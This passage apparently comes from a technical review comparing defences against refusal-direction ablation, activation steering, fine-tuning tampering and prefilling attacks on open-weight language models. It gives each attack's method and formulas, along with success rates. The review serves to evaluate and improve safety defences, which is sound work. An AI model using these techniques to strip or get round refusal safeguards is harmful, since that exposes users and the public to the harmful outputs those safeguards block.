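Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for the cause of such side effects. They used nine vectors meant to change traits such as sycophancy, openness or willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. To compute each vector, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that expresses the trait and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the difference in activations.

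They added these vectors to six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Without a jailbreak prompt, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with one of two simple jailbreak templates, the rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the vector. The meaning of the trait poorly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models refuse more.

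A vector's similarity to the refusal direction was a much better predictor of its effect on attack success. The researchers measured each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how fast attack success changed as they increased the steering strength. Under the template that asks for an agreeable opening, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal raised attack success, and vectors that pointed towards refusal lowered it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship under this template but a strong one under the other.

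The effect was steeper in larger models. For each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity, the change in attack success per unit of steering strength was about 19 points lower in Qwen2.5-32B and about 4 points lower in Llama-2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, and they did not scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors could explain part of the trend.

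To test whether the overlap causes the change, they removed it from each vector v:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

This ablates the refusal direction r from the steering vector instead of from the activations. When the researchers steered with v′, the average change in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen2.5-14B under the first template, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. If the overlap were the whole cause, steering with v′ should have left attack success almost unchanged.

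The overlap therefore predicts the effect well but directly accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves other directions too, or that later layers turn the edited vector back into a change along the refusal direction. A third possibility, which a correlation across only nine vectors per model cannot rule out, is that vectors that oppose refusal also share some other feature that weakens safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) learns which part of a steering vector degrades safety, rather than assuming it is the refusal direction, and removes that part while trying to keep the intended effect.

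Li and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, which would have been a useful control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it should barely change the attack success rate if overlap is what matters. If it weakened refusal anyway, part of the harm would come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. Yu and colleagues had ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors, but their ranking doesn't give the number of harmful answers that the random vectors produced.

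Li and colleagues handled incoherent answers more carefully than many studies do. Their judge could label an answer incomprehensible, and they excluded these answers from the attack success rate. Excluding them could inflate the rate under strong steering. If 90 of 100 answers were gibberish and six of the other ten were harmful, the rate would be 60%, although the attacker would have only six useful answers. But fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible in nearly all of their tests, so the effect on their results was small.

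### Steering along the direction that a defence learned

Shah and colleagues used steering to examine the activation-level defence in their study, which is called activation consistency training. In symbols, it minimises

L = Σ_l Σ_t ‖h(x′)_l,t − h₀(x)_l,t‖²

where x is the plain request, x′ the disguised one, h₀ the activations in a frozen copy of the original model, and h those in the model being trained. The sum covers every layer l and the last few tokens t before the model starts to reason, which are the same in both versions. A second term applies the same loss to harmless requests, to limit changes in ordinary behaviour.

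To see what the training had changed, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the trained and the original model at those tokens, which gave one direction per layer. On Qwen3-8B, adding the direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreak prompts, and subtracting the direction from the trained model made it answer them. Neither edit had much effect at a strength of 1, but at 10 the behaviour of the two models had almost reversed.

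The added direction caused almost no refusals of harmless requests at strengths up to 5, but it caused refusals of about 21% of them at the highest strength. At moderate strengths it therefore affected jailbreak prompts far more than harmless requests. Shah and colleagues identified refusals by their opening words, a method that can miscount evasive answers, but they also read a sample of the answers that did not open with a refusal.

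Both edits worked clearly in the two Qwen3 models but only partly in Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had tuned the strength of the edits separately for each model, and they suggest that better settings might give a cleaner result. A failure to steer these models is therefore weak evidence that their defence is spread over more directions.

The trained Qwen3-8B held up much better against other attacks. The adaptive attacker that wrote jailbreak prompts never succeeded against it. In a form of prefilling, the researchers replaced a trained model's chain of thought with reasoning from the original model that argued for compliance. All five trained models still refused at least 98% of these requests. Qwen3-8B refused all 82 test prompts even when the researchers added the first sentence of a harmful answer.

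The steering test is artificial in one way, because the attacker needs both the original model and the trained one to compute the direction, and someone who has the original could use that instead. A more realistic attacker would estimate a direction from the trained model alone, which Shah and colleagues did not try.

Steering tests on reasoning models also require a choice about how to handle the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which argues that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal, compares three set-ups: the steered model keeps its original chain of thought, writes a new one under steering, or answers without one. The paper also takes the refusal direction from two places, the end of the request and the end of the reasoning. A test that uses only one of these combinations could miss an attack that works with another.

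### Defences against ablation remain largely untested

A brief search found no defence built against ablation that had also been tested with activation steering, though such a test may exist. Circuit breakers have been tested with steering, but Zou and colleagues designed them to block harmful output in general, not to resist ablation.

Brugere and colleagues overgeneralise when they criticise developers of earlier defences for each testing at most one attack from the ablation family. Muhamed and colleagues tested their decoy defence against several, although all of those attacks remove directions rather than add them.

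Steering only along the refusal direction would also be too narrow a test. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for vectors that cause large, consistent changes in a model's later activations, without using any examples of jailbreaks. They found 128 such vectors for each of three ordinary chat models and added them one at a time. For a typical harmful request, 62 of the 128 vectors produced a harmful answer from Llama-3 8B, 75 from Qwen2.5-7B and 94 from Mistral 7B.

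The average cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.03 to 0.06. If 62 vectors were exactly perpendicular to one another, their average absolute cosine similarity with any single direction would be at most 0.13. Most of the successful vectors therefore can't have pointed strongly away from one refusal direction at the layer where the researchers added them, although later layers may have turned them into a change along that direction.

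Chen and colleagues used vectors of this kind to train a defence that pushes activations back towards refusal while the model runs. It kept the success rates of six families of jailbreak prompts mostly below 5%. But the defence is a separate component, so, like a filter, it would not protect an openly released model.

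## Whether weakness to one attack predicts weakness to another

Few developers have tested their defences against every kind of attack. This would matter less if the result of one attack predicted the results of others, because an evaluator could then run a few strong attacks and infer the rest. There is fairly good evidence that one attack's result predicts another's in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge, but much less in models trained to refuse.

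### The case for a few strong attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Testers can't try them all, so the worst answer they find is only a lower limit on the worst that prompts could elicit. Che, Casper and colleagues propose also testing models with tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights. This adds a safety margin, as when engineers design buildings for several times the load they expect.

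Casper (2025) gives the reasoning in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the same work. Models learn things in pretraining that could help someone do harm, and safety training mostly leaves that knowledge in place. All attacks are ways to reach the same hidden abilities, and in the studies Casper cites, fine-tuning reached them at least as well as any other method. A model that resists fine-tuning should therefore also resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. By this argument, fine-tuning attacks are worth testing even on closed models, whose users can only send prompts.

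Fine-tuning also takes little computation. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it needed at most 50 training steps according to the settings in their appendix, or 16 according to the main text, while a suffix search ran the model at least 5,000 times.

However, this argument is not a proof. Someone who could change the weights without limit could make a model produce any text, but a short training run on one dataset might fail to elicit behavior that a clever prompt would. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning elicits more than prompting does.

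### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with potential use in weapons. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one released by TAR's developers, for a total of 65. They measured an attack by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on that subject.

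Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three searched automatically for effective strings of tokens, one had a language model write and revise a suffix, and one was a handwritten introduction. The six tampering attacks were:

- a perturbation of the input embeddings, optimised to raise accuracy
- a similar perturbation of the activations at one layer
- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that matter least
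- fine-tuning on harmless text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning a small adapter on biology papers

None of these removes a refusal direction. The perturbation at one layer comes closest to activation steering, but it applies only to a fixed piece of text before each question.

A model can also score badly on biology because the training has damaged it. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

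S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − W_rand)

W and W′ are the accuracies on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, U and U′ are the corresponding average scores on three tests of general ability, and W_rand is the accuracy from guessing. A score of 1 means that the model has lost all the targeted knowledge and nothing else. TAR lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 42 points but also lowered general ability by 38, so it scored only 0.09. Circuit breakers, used here for unlearning, scored 0.96. The analysis that follows gives more weight to models with higher scores.

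### Shared dimensions of robustness

Che and colleagues tested whether the 11 attacks exploit related weaknesses, so that a model's result under one helps predict its results under the others. They applied principal component analysis to a table of each model's result under each attack. This method ranks combinations of attacks, called components, by how much the models differ on them. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks were unrelated and their results varied equally, three components would account for only about 27%.

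The 89% probably overstates how much the attacks have in common. Che and colleagues centred the results but did not scale them, so attacks with large effects dominate the total variance. In the best version from each unlearning method, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points and the strongest tampering attack by 8 to 47. Three components could therefore describe the fine-tuning results well but the prompt results poorly. Nearly all of the 65 models also come from only eight methods, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from a sample of that size.

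Any two prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.97 across the models, so a model weak against one was usually weak against the rest. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with prompt attacks and with one another. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers did not, and even different runs of it gave considerably different results.

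### Predicting and bounding prompt attacks

Che and colleagues then used the results of a few attacks on a model to predict how well the best prompt attack would do against it. They fitted the prediction on seven unlearning methods and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each method had been the one tested. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

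The gain is small, but the test favoured prompt attacks because the two strongest were both gradient searches. They had a correlation of 0.88, so each predicted the other well, but a new kind of attack might not resemble either.

The success of fine-tuning attacks was more reliable as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks than as a predictor of it. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a confidential prompt attack, which the researchers working on the defences never saw, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

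The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best version from five of the eight methods. RMU, ELM and RepNoise are other unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Tampering minus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 points |
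| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 points |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 points |

The bound is useful when tampering fails. From TAR's 36% under tampering, an evaluator would have expected prompt attacks to reach at most 36%, and the best reached 29%. The bound is less informative when tampering succeeds. Tampering defeated RepNoise almost completely, but the best prompt attack raised its accuracy by only one point. Nor can the bound be used to rank models by their resistance to prompts, since RMU resisted tampering better than circuit breakers did but resisted prompts less well.

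The bound did not hold for the original model, perhaps because nothing had been suppressed for tampering to recover. It also depends on the task. On a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, tampering results added little information about a model's performance beyond its WMDP-Bio accuracy.

### From removed knowledge to refusal

The unlearning results may not carry over to refusal, because unlearning is supposed to leave the model unable to answer, whereas a model that refuses can usually still answer. The difference was smaller in practice, since most of the unlearning methods had evidently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. One training step on 64 harmless biology papers restored more than 25 points of accuracy for six of the eight methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) keeps dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and reports models that appear to resist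 more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. No attack can make a model reveal something it never learned, but refusal training doesn't provide that protection.

Che and colleagues repeated their analysis on nine existing versions of Llama-3 8B, scoring answers to harmful requests with a StrongREJECT grader. One was the original model, seven were trained for stronger refusal with methods including circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR, and one was trained to comply with every request. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but such a high figure is easier to reach with only nine models, which can differ in at most eight independent ways however many attacks are run.

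With only nine models, there was no clear correlation between how well tampering and prompt attacks worked. Fine-tuning still did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight models; the ninth already complied without an attack. For those eight, the fine-tuning results were therefore an upper bound on the prompt attack results, but they gave no such bound on Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering results did correlate with Cascade's, so they gave some idea of which models were weaker, but not of how badly a model could fail. This is a serious limitation because human testers also broke several of these defences in long conversations.

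Ablation was not among the 11 attacks, and the little evidence available suggests that weakness to ablation is a poor predictor of weakness to other attacks. Xie and colleagues tested five differently trained versions of Llama-3 8B under ablation and prefilling. The correlation between the two success rates was −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five models. Brugere and colleagues found that latent adversarial training also protected much better against one attack than the other, with an average harm score over eight base models of 0.003 under prefilling and 0.436 under ablation.

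### Defences tuned against the predictor

Even when weakness to one attack correlates with weakness to another across models, the correlation may not hold for a particular defence. Two attacks give similar results when both depend on a common property, such as how firmly a model refuses. Training against one attack may change its results without changing that property.

In Kuo and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the undefended model, SEAM and TAR had no training against ablation, and they ranked in the same order by ablation's success rate as by fine-tuning's. ART, which trains against simulated ablation, lowered ablation's success rate to 65%. A straight line fitted to the other three models predicts that fine-tuning would succeed against ART about 22% of the time, but it succeeded 76.8% of the time. Three models are far too few for a reliable prediction, but the error is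 in the direction one would expect if training against ablation protects less against fine-tuning.

Choosing the training run with the lowest attack success rate can make a defence look effective when it does nothing. Suppose an attack's measured success rate varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who keeps the lowest of 40 runs will, on average, report a rate about 11 points below the mean. If a second attack's success rate varies independently of the first, the chosen run will, on average, show no improvement against it.

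Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tuned a defence against a weak attack, then tested it against a stronger one. They chose settings for Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, to do well against a fine-tuning attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning lowered the StrongREJECT score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, where 1 is the most harmful, even though the researchers searched again for the best attack settings after tuning. When they removed the limits on steps and harmful data, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence setting and model they tried. The two attacks differed only in strength, so results on the weak one should have predicted results on the strong one unusually well.

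The same problem may explain a discrepancy that Hossain and colleagues cite from an earlier review. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

Che and colleagues' correlations provide little evidence about such cases. Of their eight unlearning methods, only TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning, and it had almost no weight in the analysis because its unlearning scores were low. The correlations therefore mostly describe models that were not trained against the strongest predictor.

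### Tampering benchmarks and tests before release

*TamperBench* covers more model families than Che and colleagues did, but it includes no prompt attacks, so it can't confirm their correlations. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning and the ninth perturbed the input embeddings. For each attack and model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

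They report that worst-case harm, meaning a model's harm score under whichever attack worked best, was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including released versions of Llama-3 8B with ReFAT, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. The ReFAT result is a reason not to predict a model's resistance to other attacks from its resistance to ablation, because Yu and colleagues had reported that an affine edit succeeded only 10.4% of the time against ReFAT on the same base model.

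TAR lowered worst-case harm by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Che and colleagues had also found that TAR resisted fine-tuning but greatly reduced the model's ability.

Fine-tuning also has a practical drawback as a conservative test. If nearly every model fails it, an evaluator can't use it to tell which ones are more likely to withstand prompts. Each of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning left every defence within 0.07 of the undefended model.

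Even the choice of harmful requests limits how well one result can predict another. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same tampered models on StrongREJECT and three other sets of harmful requests, the increases in harm correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71. Correlations measured only on versions of Llama-3 8B may also not hold for other base models, since chat training seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models slightly easier.

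It is unclear how many developers of open models run tampering tests before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have tested later ones more broadly. Tampering tests are useful for an open model even if weakness to tampering doesn't correlate with weakness to prompt attacks, because anyone who downloads the weights can carry out the same attacks.

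## Seven defences under the same five attacks

The tests described so far used different base models, judges and attack settings, so defences are hard to compare across papers. Brugere and colleagues trained seven defences on the same eight models and attacked each in the same five ways. Their own method, INSEP, ranked first overall. The other six defences' results depended heavily on the attack.

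### How INSEP works

Decoys and aliases mislead the search for the refusal direction by adding something to the model. INSEP instead reduces the difference that the search measures. It trains the model until harmful and harmless requests have nearly the same coordinates along the estimated direction, while the model still refuses the harmful ones.

Let p be the coordinate of a request's activations along the direction at one layer, measured at the last token. The separability of the two groups is

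d = (mean of p for harmful requests − mean of p for harmless requests)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

In the earlier example, harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones average −2. If both groups have a variance of 1, d is 25/2, or 12.5. Shrinking all activations to a tenth of their size would leave d at 12.5, because the squared gap and the variances would both fall by a factor of 100. The model can therefore lower d only by making the groups overlap. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.4 with the same variances, d would be 0.02, and ablation would move the average harmful request by only 0.6.

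A model could also reach a low d by losing the ability to refuse, so training minimises

L = λ_d·d/d₀ + λ_r·R + λ_c·C + λ_p·P

Here d covers the layers where separability is highest, and d₀ is its value before training. R is the loss on the original model's refusals of harmful requests, C is the loss on its answers to harmless ones, and P is the loss on refusals that follow an agreeable opening. The λs weight the terms. At each step, the program draws 128 requests of each kind, keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to separate, and recomputes the direction from them.

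On Llama-3.2-1B, a randomly chosen harmful request had a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, where 50% is chance. The trained model still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time along another direction, chosen to account for the spread of the activations. But ablating that direction produced an average harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues infer that this direction represents the content of a request and not the decision to refuse, because it already separates the groups at the model's first layer.

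### The models, attacks and scores

ReFAT, ART and AMRA, three of the six rival defences, were designed to resist ablation. The other three are circuit breakers, targeted latent adversarial training, and Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The base models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. AMRA could not run on Phi-4 because of how that model stores its weights.

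Four of the attacks edit the weights: plain ablation, affine editing, automated search with Heretic, and an attack that clusters the activations on harmful requests and removes several directions at once. The fifth is prefilling. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times per model and ran three of the weight edits with three samples of requests each, which gave 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model.

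A StrongREJECT classifier scores the harm of each answer from 0 to 1. A separate language model judges whether answers are coherent, whether they address the question directly, and whether the model refuses harmless requests. The composite score combines these measures:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, M/M₀)

where M and M₀ are accuracy on MMLU with and without the defence. Because the formula uses the lowest of the three quality scores, a model cannot make up for heavy over-refusal by being coherent.

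The paper gives one set of quality scores per defence rather than one per attack, so the scores apparently describe the defended model before any attack. An edit that garbles the answers could therefore still produce a low harm score. The researchers limited this risk for three of the edits by penalising layers where the edit greatly changed ordinary output.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

The table gives average harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B under each attack. The last two columns give the composite, calculated once with the average of the five harm scores and once with the highest (worst-case harm).

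| Defence | Affine edit | Plain ablation | Several directions | Automated search | Prefilling | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.374 | 0.160 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| Booster | 0.171 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
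| None | 0.576 | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.582 | 0.797 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

Of the eight models, the one trained with latent adversarial training ranks first under prefilling (harm score 0.002), third under affine editing, fifth under plain ablation and seventh under automated search (0.862). A developer who ran only one attack could have judged it the best defence or worse than no defence, depending on the attack.

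Prefilling was a weak test on this model, since it scored only 0.101 with no defence. But latent adversarial training does protect against prefilling, as it reduced the attack's score on Mistral 7B from 0.773 to 0.008.

The gap between affine editing and ablation is more surprising, because both attacks estimate their direction from the same requests. Latent adversarial training scored 0.109 under affine editing and 0.608 under ablation. On Qwen3-14B, the scores were 0.007 and 0.813. In the earlier numerical example, affine editing was the harder attack to withstand, but here ablation was. Brugere and colleagues don't explain this. The affine edit may have damaged the answers, or later layers may have restored the refusal, which the example does not allow for.

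### Average and worst-case harm

For latent adversarial training, the five harm scores average 0.355. Its lowest quality score is 0.833, for directness, and it keeps 99.1% of the original MMLU accuracy. The two composites are therefore

(1 − 0.355) × 0.833 × 0.991 = 0.53

(1 − 0.862) × 0.833 × 0.991 = 0.11

INSEP has an average harm of 0.0754 and a worst-case harm of 0.171. Its lowest quality score is 0.936, and its MMLU accuracy did not fall, so the corresponding figures are

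(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 = 0.865

(1 − 0.171) × 0.936 = 0.776

The average shows how broadly a defence works across the attacks, but it depends on which attacks the researchers included. Adding another weak attack would raise most of the averages. Worst-case harm is more relevant for an openly released model, because an attacker with the weights can try every method and keep the most effective one.

The next table averages both composites over the base models. Its last column gives each defence's lowest score on any one model for coherence, directness or answering harmless requests.

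| Defence | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst-case harm | Lowest quality score on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |

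Ranking by worst-case harm instead of average harm moves AMRA from last place to third and latent adversarial training from fourth to seventh. Two defences score below the undefended model on average harm, but none does on worst-case harm.

Automated search was the most harmful attack on all eight undefended models, but not always on defended ones. On four of the eight models, INSEP did worst against the removal of several directions. For ART and AMRA, the order of the five attacks varied so much between base models that it was statistically indistinguishable from random. Testing with a single attack, even automated search, would therefore not have been enough to rank these defences.

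### Broken models that score as safe

Gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal all get low harm scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, latent adversarial training had a harm score of at most 0.004 under every attack, but the model also refused 87% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its composite score was 0.087. On Gemma-2-2B, AMRA had a harm score of at most 0.009, but only 18.6% of the model's answers were coherent and its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 58.2% to 28.5%.

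More than one group has seen these failures. When Muhamed and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Yi-1.5 9B, ablation never succeeded, but the model answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions and got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench. Its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A model can evidently lose all its usefulness without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions, yet several earlier papers relied on MMLU to check that a defence had done no damage.

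A keyword matcher can make the opposite error when scoring evasive answers. Brugere and colleagues sent 500 harmful requests to Llama-3.2-1B trained with ART. In 163 responses, the model only said it didn't understand or asked for clarification, and the keyword matcher didn't count these as refusals. When the researchers repeated the request or told the model to continue, none of the 163 conversations led to a harmful answer. However, the model was similarly evasive with ordinary users, and only 67% of its answers in the quality test addressed the question directly.

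The composite penalises such models, though perhaps not enough. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers had the highest worst-case composite, 0.581 against 0.559 for INSEP, even though 38% of the model's answers were incoherent. INSEP's answers were coherent 99.7% of the time, but its worst-case harm was 0.373. Which is better depends on whether the developer cares more about preventing harm or having a working model, and multiplying the scores together hides that choice.

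### How earlier defences had been tested

Brugere and colleagues also surveyed how the developers of eight earlier defences had tested them. By their count, the developers tested five against one ablation-type attack each and the other three against none. Only circuit breakers were tested against another kind of representation attack, activation steering. Only one of the eight papers, the one on extended refusals, measured coherence.

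Papers on attacks had a similar gap. Of the seven ablation-type attacks in the survey, six had been tested only on undefended models. The seventh, which removes several directions, had also been tested on circuit breakers. Someone choosing a defence therefore had almost no results for the newer attacks against the newer defences.

The decoy paper of September 2026 is one exception, which appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their evaluation. Their count of ablation-type attacks is also slightly too low for DeepRefusal. Its developers had tried directions from the cone method, which the survey lists as a separate attack.

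INSEP ranked first among the seven defences tested, but the new comparison leaves out decoys, DeepRefusal and extended refusals, all of which were built to resist ablation.

### Advantages for INSEP

INSEP's developers chose the attacks and the scoring formula, and they developed their method alongside this evaluation. For example, they selected its training data by comparing how well different collections protected Llama-3.2-1B. The other defences mostly ran at their published default settings, which their developers had chosen for other models and tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers at these settings scored almost the same as the undefended model in nearly every column, so the training had probably changed the model very little.

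To give the rivals a better chance, Brugere and colleagues ran an automated search over about 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. They list three models from each search, and the table gives the best composite score among the three. The last column shows the result of applying the worst-case formula to that model's published scores.

| Defence | Default settings, average harm | Tuned, average harm | Tuned, worst-case harm |
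|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.93 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.419 | 0.743 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.51 |
| ReFAT | 0.292 | 0.398 | 0.26 |

Tuning raised the composite score of circuit breakers from 0.459 to 0.763, so their original settings caused much of their poor result. But the tuned model's harm score was still 0.824 under plain ablation, compared with at most 0.031 under the other four attacks. The tuning program measured harm only under affine editing and prefilling, and it found settings that stopped both but left plain ablation as effective as on the undefended model.

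Automated search scored only 0.011 on the same model, even though it tries many ablation edits and plain ablation worked very well. A search can evidently miss a simple edit that works, so testing with a stronger attack doesn't remove the need to test with the basic one.

AMRA's tuned worst-case score of 0.73 is close to the 0.776 INSEP reached at its default settings. It is also higher than the 0.63 and 0.66 obtained by the same calculation for the other two INSEP models listed from the search. INSEP's lead over a well-tuned rival may therefore be smaller than it appears from the default results. But each tuned score comes from a single training run, and the researchers ran this search on only one of the eight models.

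INSEP had two other advantages, which matter less. It trains on refusals after an agreeable opening, which prepared it for prefilling. Without the prefilling results, it still ranks first on seven of the eight models and trails ART by only 0.006 on the eighth, Mistral 7B. The attackers' requests also came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training data. When the researchers estimated the direction from a different collection on Llama-3.2-1B, ablation scored 0.033 against INSEP and 0.489 against the undefended model.

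It is less clear how much of INSEP's success comes from making the groups overlap. On Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers removed the separability term and picked training requests at random, the composite was 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method in the same experiment and 0.470 without a defence. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from training the model to keep its refusals and its ordinary answers. The overlap clearly mattered against plain ablation, where harm rose from 0.052 to 0.430 without it.

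### Why ReFAT did worse than no defence

ReFAT's composite with average harm was below the undefended model's on five of the eight base models. This is surprising because ReFAT trains models to refuse with their refusal direction removed, and it conflicts with other tests. Yu and colleagues had reported large improvements on three models. Muhamed and colleagues found that ReFAT lowered the success rate of standard ablation on all six models they tried, for example from 90.7% to 8.4% on Qwen3 8B.

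Brugere and colleagues wrote their own version of ReFAT because its developers, Yu and colleagues, had not released their code. They also trained it on different data, using BeaverTails for refusals and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with short answers, for ordinary requests. Yu and colleagues had taken harmful requests from the data used to train circuit breakers and ordinary conversations from UltraChat.

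This training may have weakened refusal in general, as fine-tuning on a similar set of harmless instructions did in Abu Shairah and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-3B. The Phi-4 results fit this explanation particularly well. ReFAT raised harm from 0.097 to 0.819 under plain ablation and from 0.090 to 0.511 under prefilling, while the share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 10.3% to 4.3%. The model apparently became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests. The comparison includes no harm scores without an attack, which would have tested this explanation directly.

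Poor settings alone probably can't explain the result, because tuning raised ReFAT's composite score on Qwen2.5-7B only to 0.398, which is still below the undefended model's score. The tuning did not vary the training data. Adding INSEP's training on agreeable openings lowered ReFAT's harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, still above the undefended model's 0.101.

The base model also matters. On Mistral 7B, both groups found a modest benefit under plain ablation. The attack's success rate fell from 86.3% to 57.6% in Muhamed and colleagues' test, and the harm score fell from 0.720 to 0.588 in the new one. Muhamed and colleagues also found that where ReFAT worked well, it could make the model answer fewer harmless questions. The released Llama-3 8B version answered 60.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 94.8% for the original model. The new results are good evidence that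 ReFAT is hard to reproduce, but weak evidence that the original method makes models less safe.

### Attacks outside the comparison

The attacks in the main comparison estimate the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, which is also where INSEP makes the two groups overlap. On Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues tried an attacker who searches the last five tokens and keeps the most effective position. INSEP's worst-case harm rose from 0.146 in the main comparison to 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150. The ordinary version still did better against this attacker than ART (0.538) and circuit breakers (0.776).

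The researchers acknowledge that they did not test attackers who find a direction by optimisation on the defended model. INSEP reduces the difference between the two averages, but such attackers don't depend on that difference.

The comparison also omits input-based jailbreaks and activation steering at varying strengths. The affine edit is the closest to steering because it adds an offset, but only at one fixed strength. INSEP might resist simple steering with the model's own difference vector, because training shortened that vector from 2.37 to 0.22 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, so subtracting it once would barely move the activations. An attacker could still increase the strength or use a vector from a related undefended model, and the paper reports neither attack.

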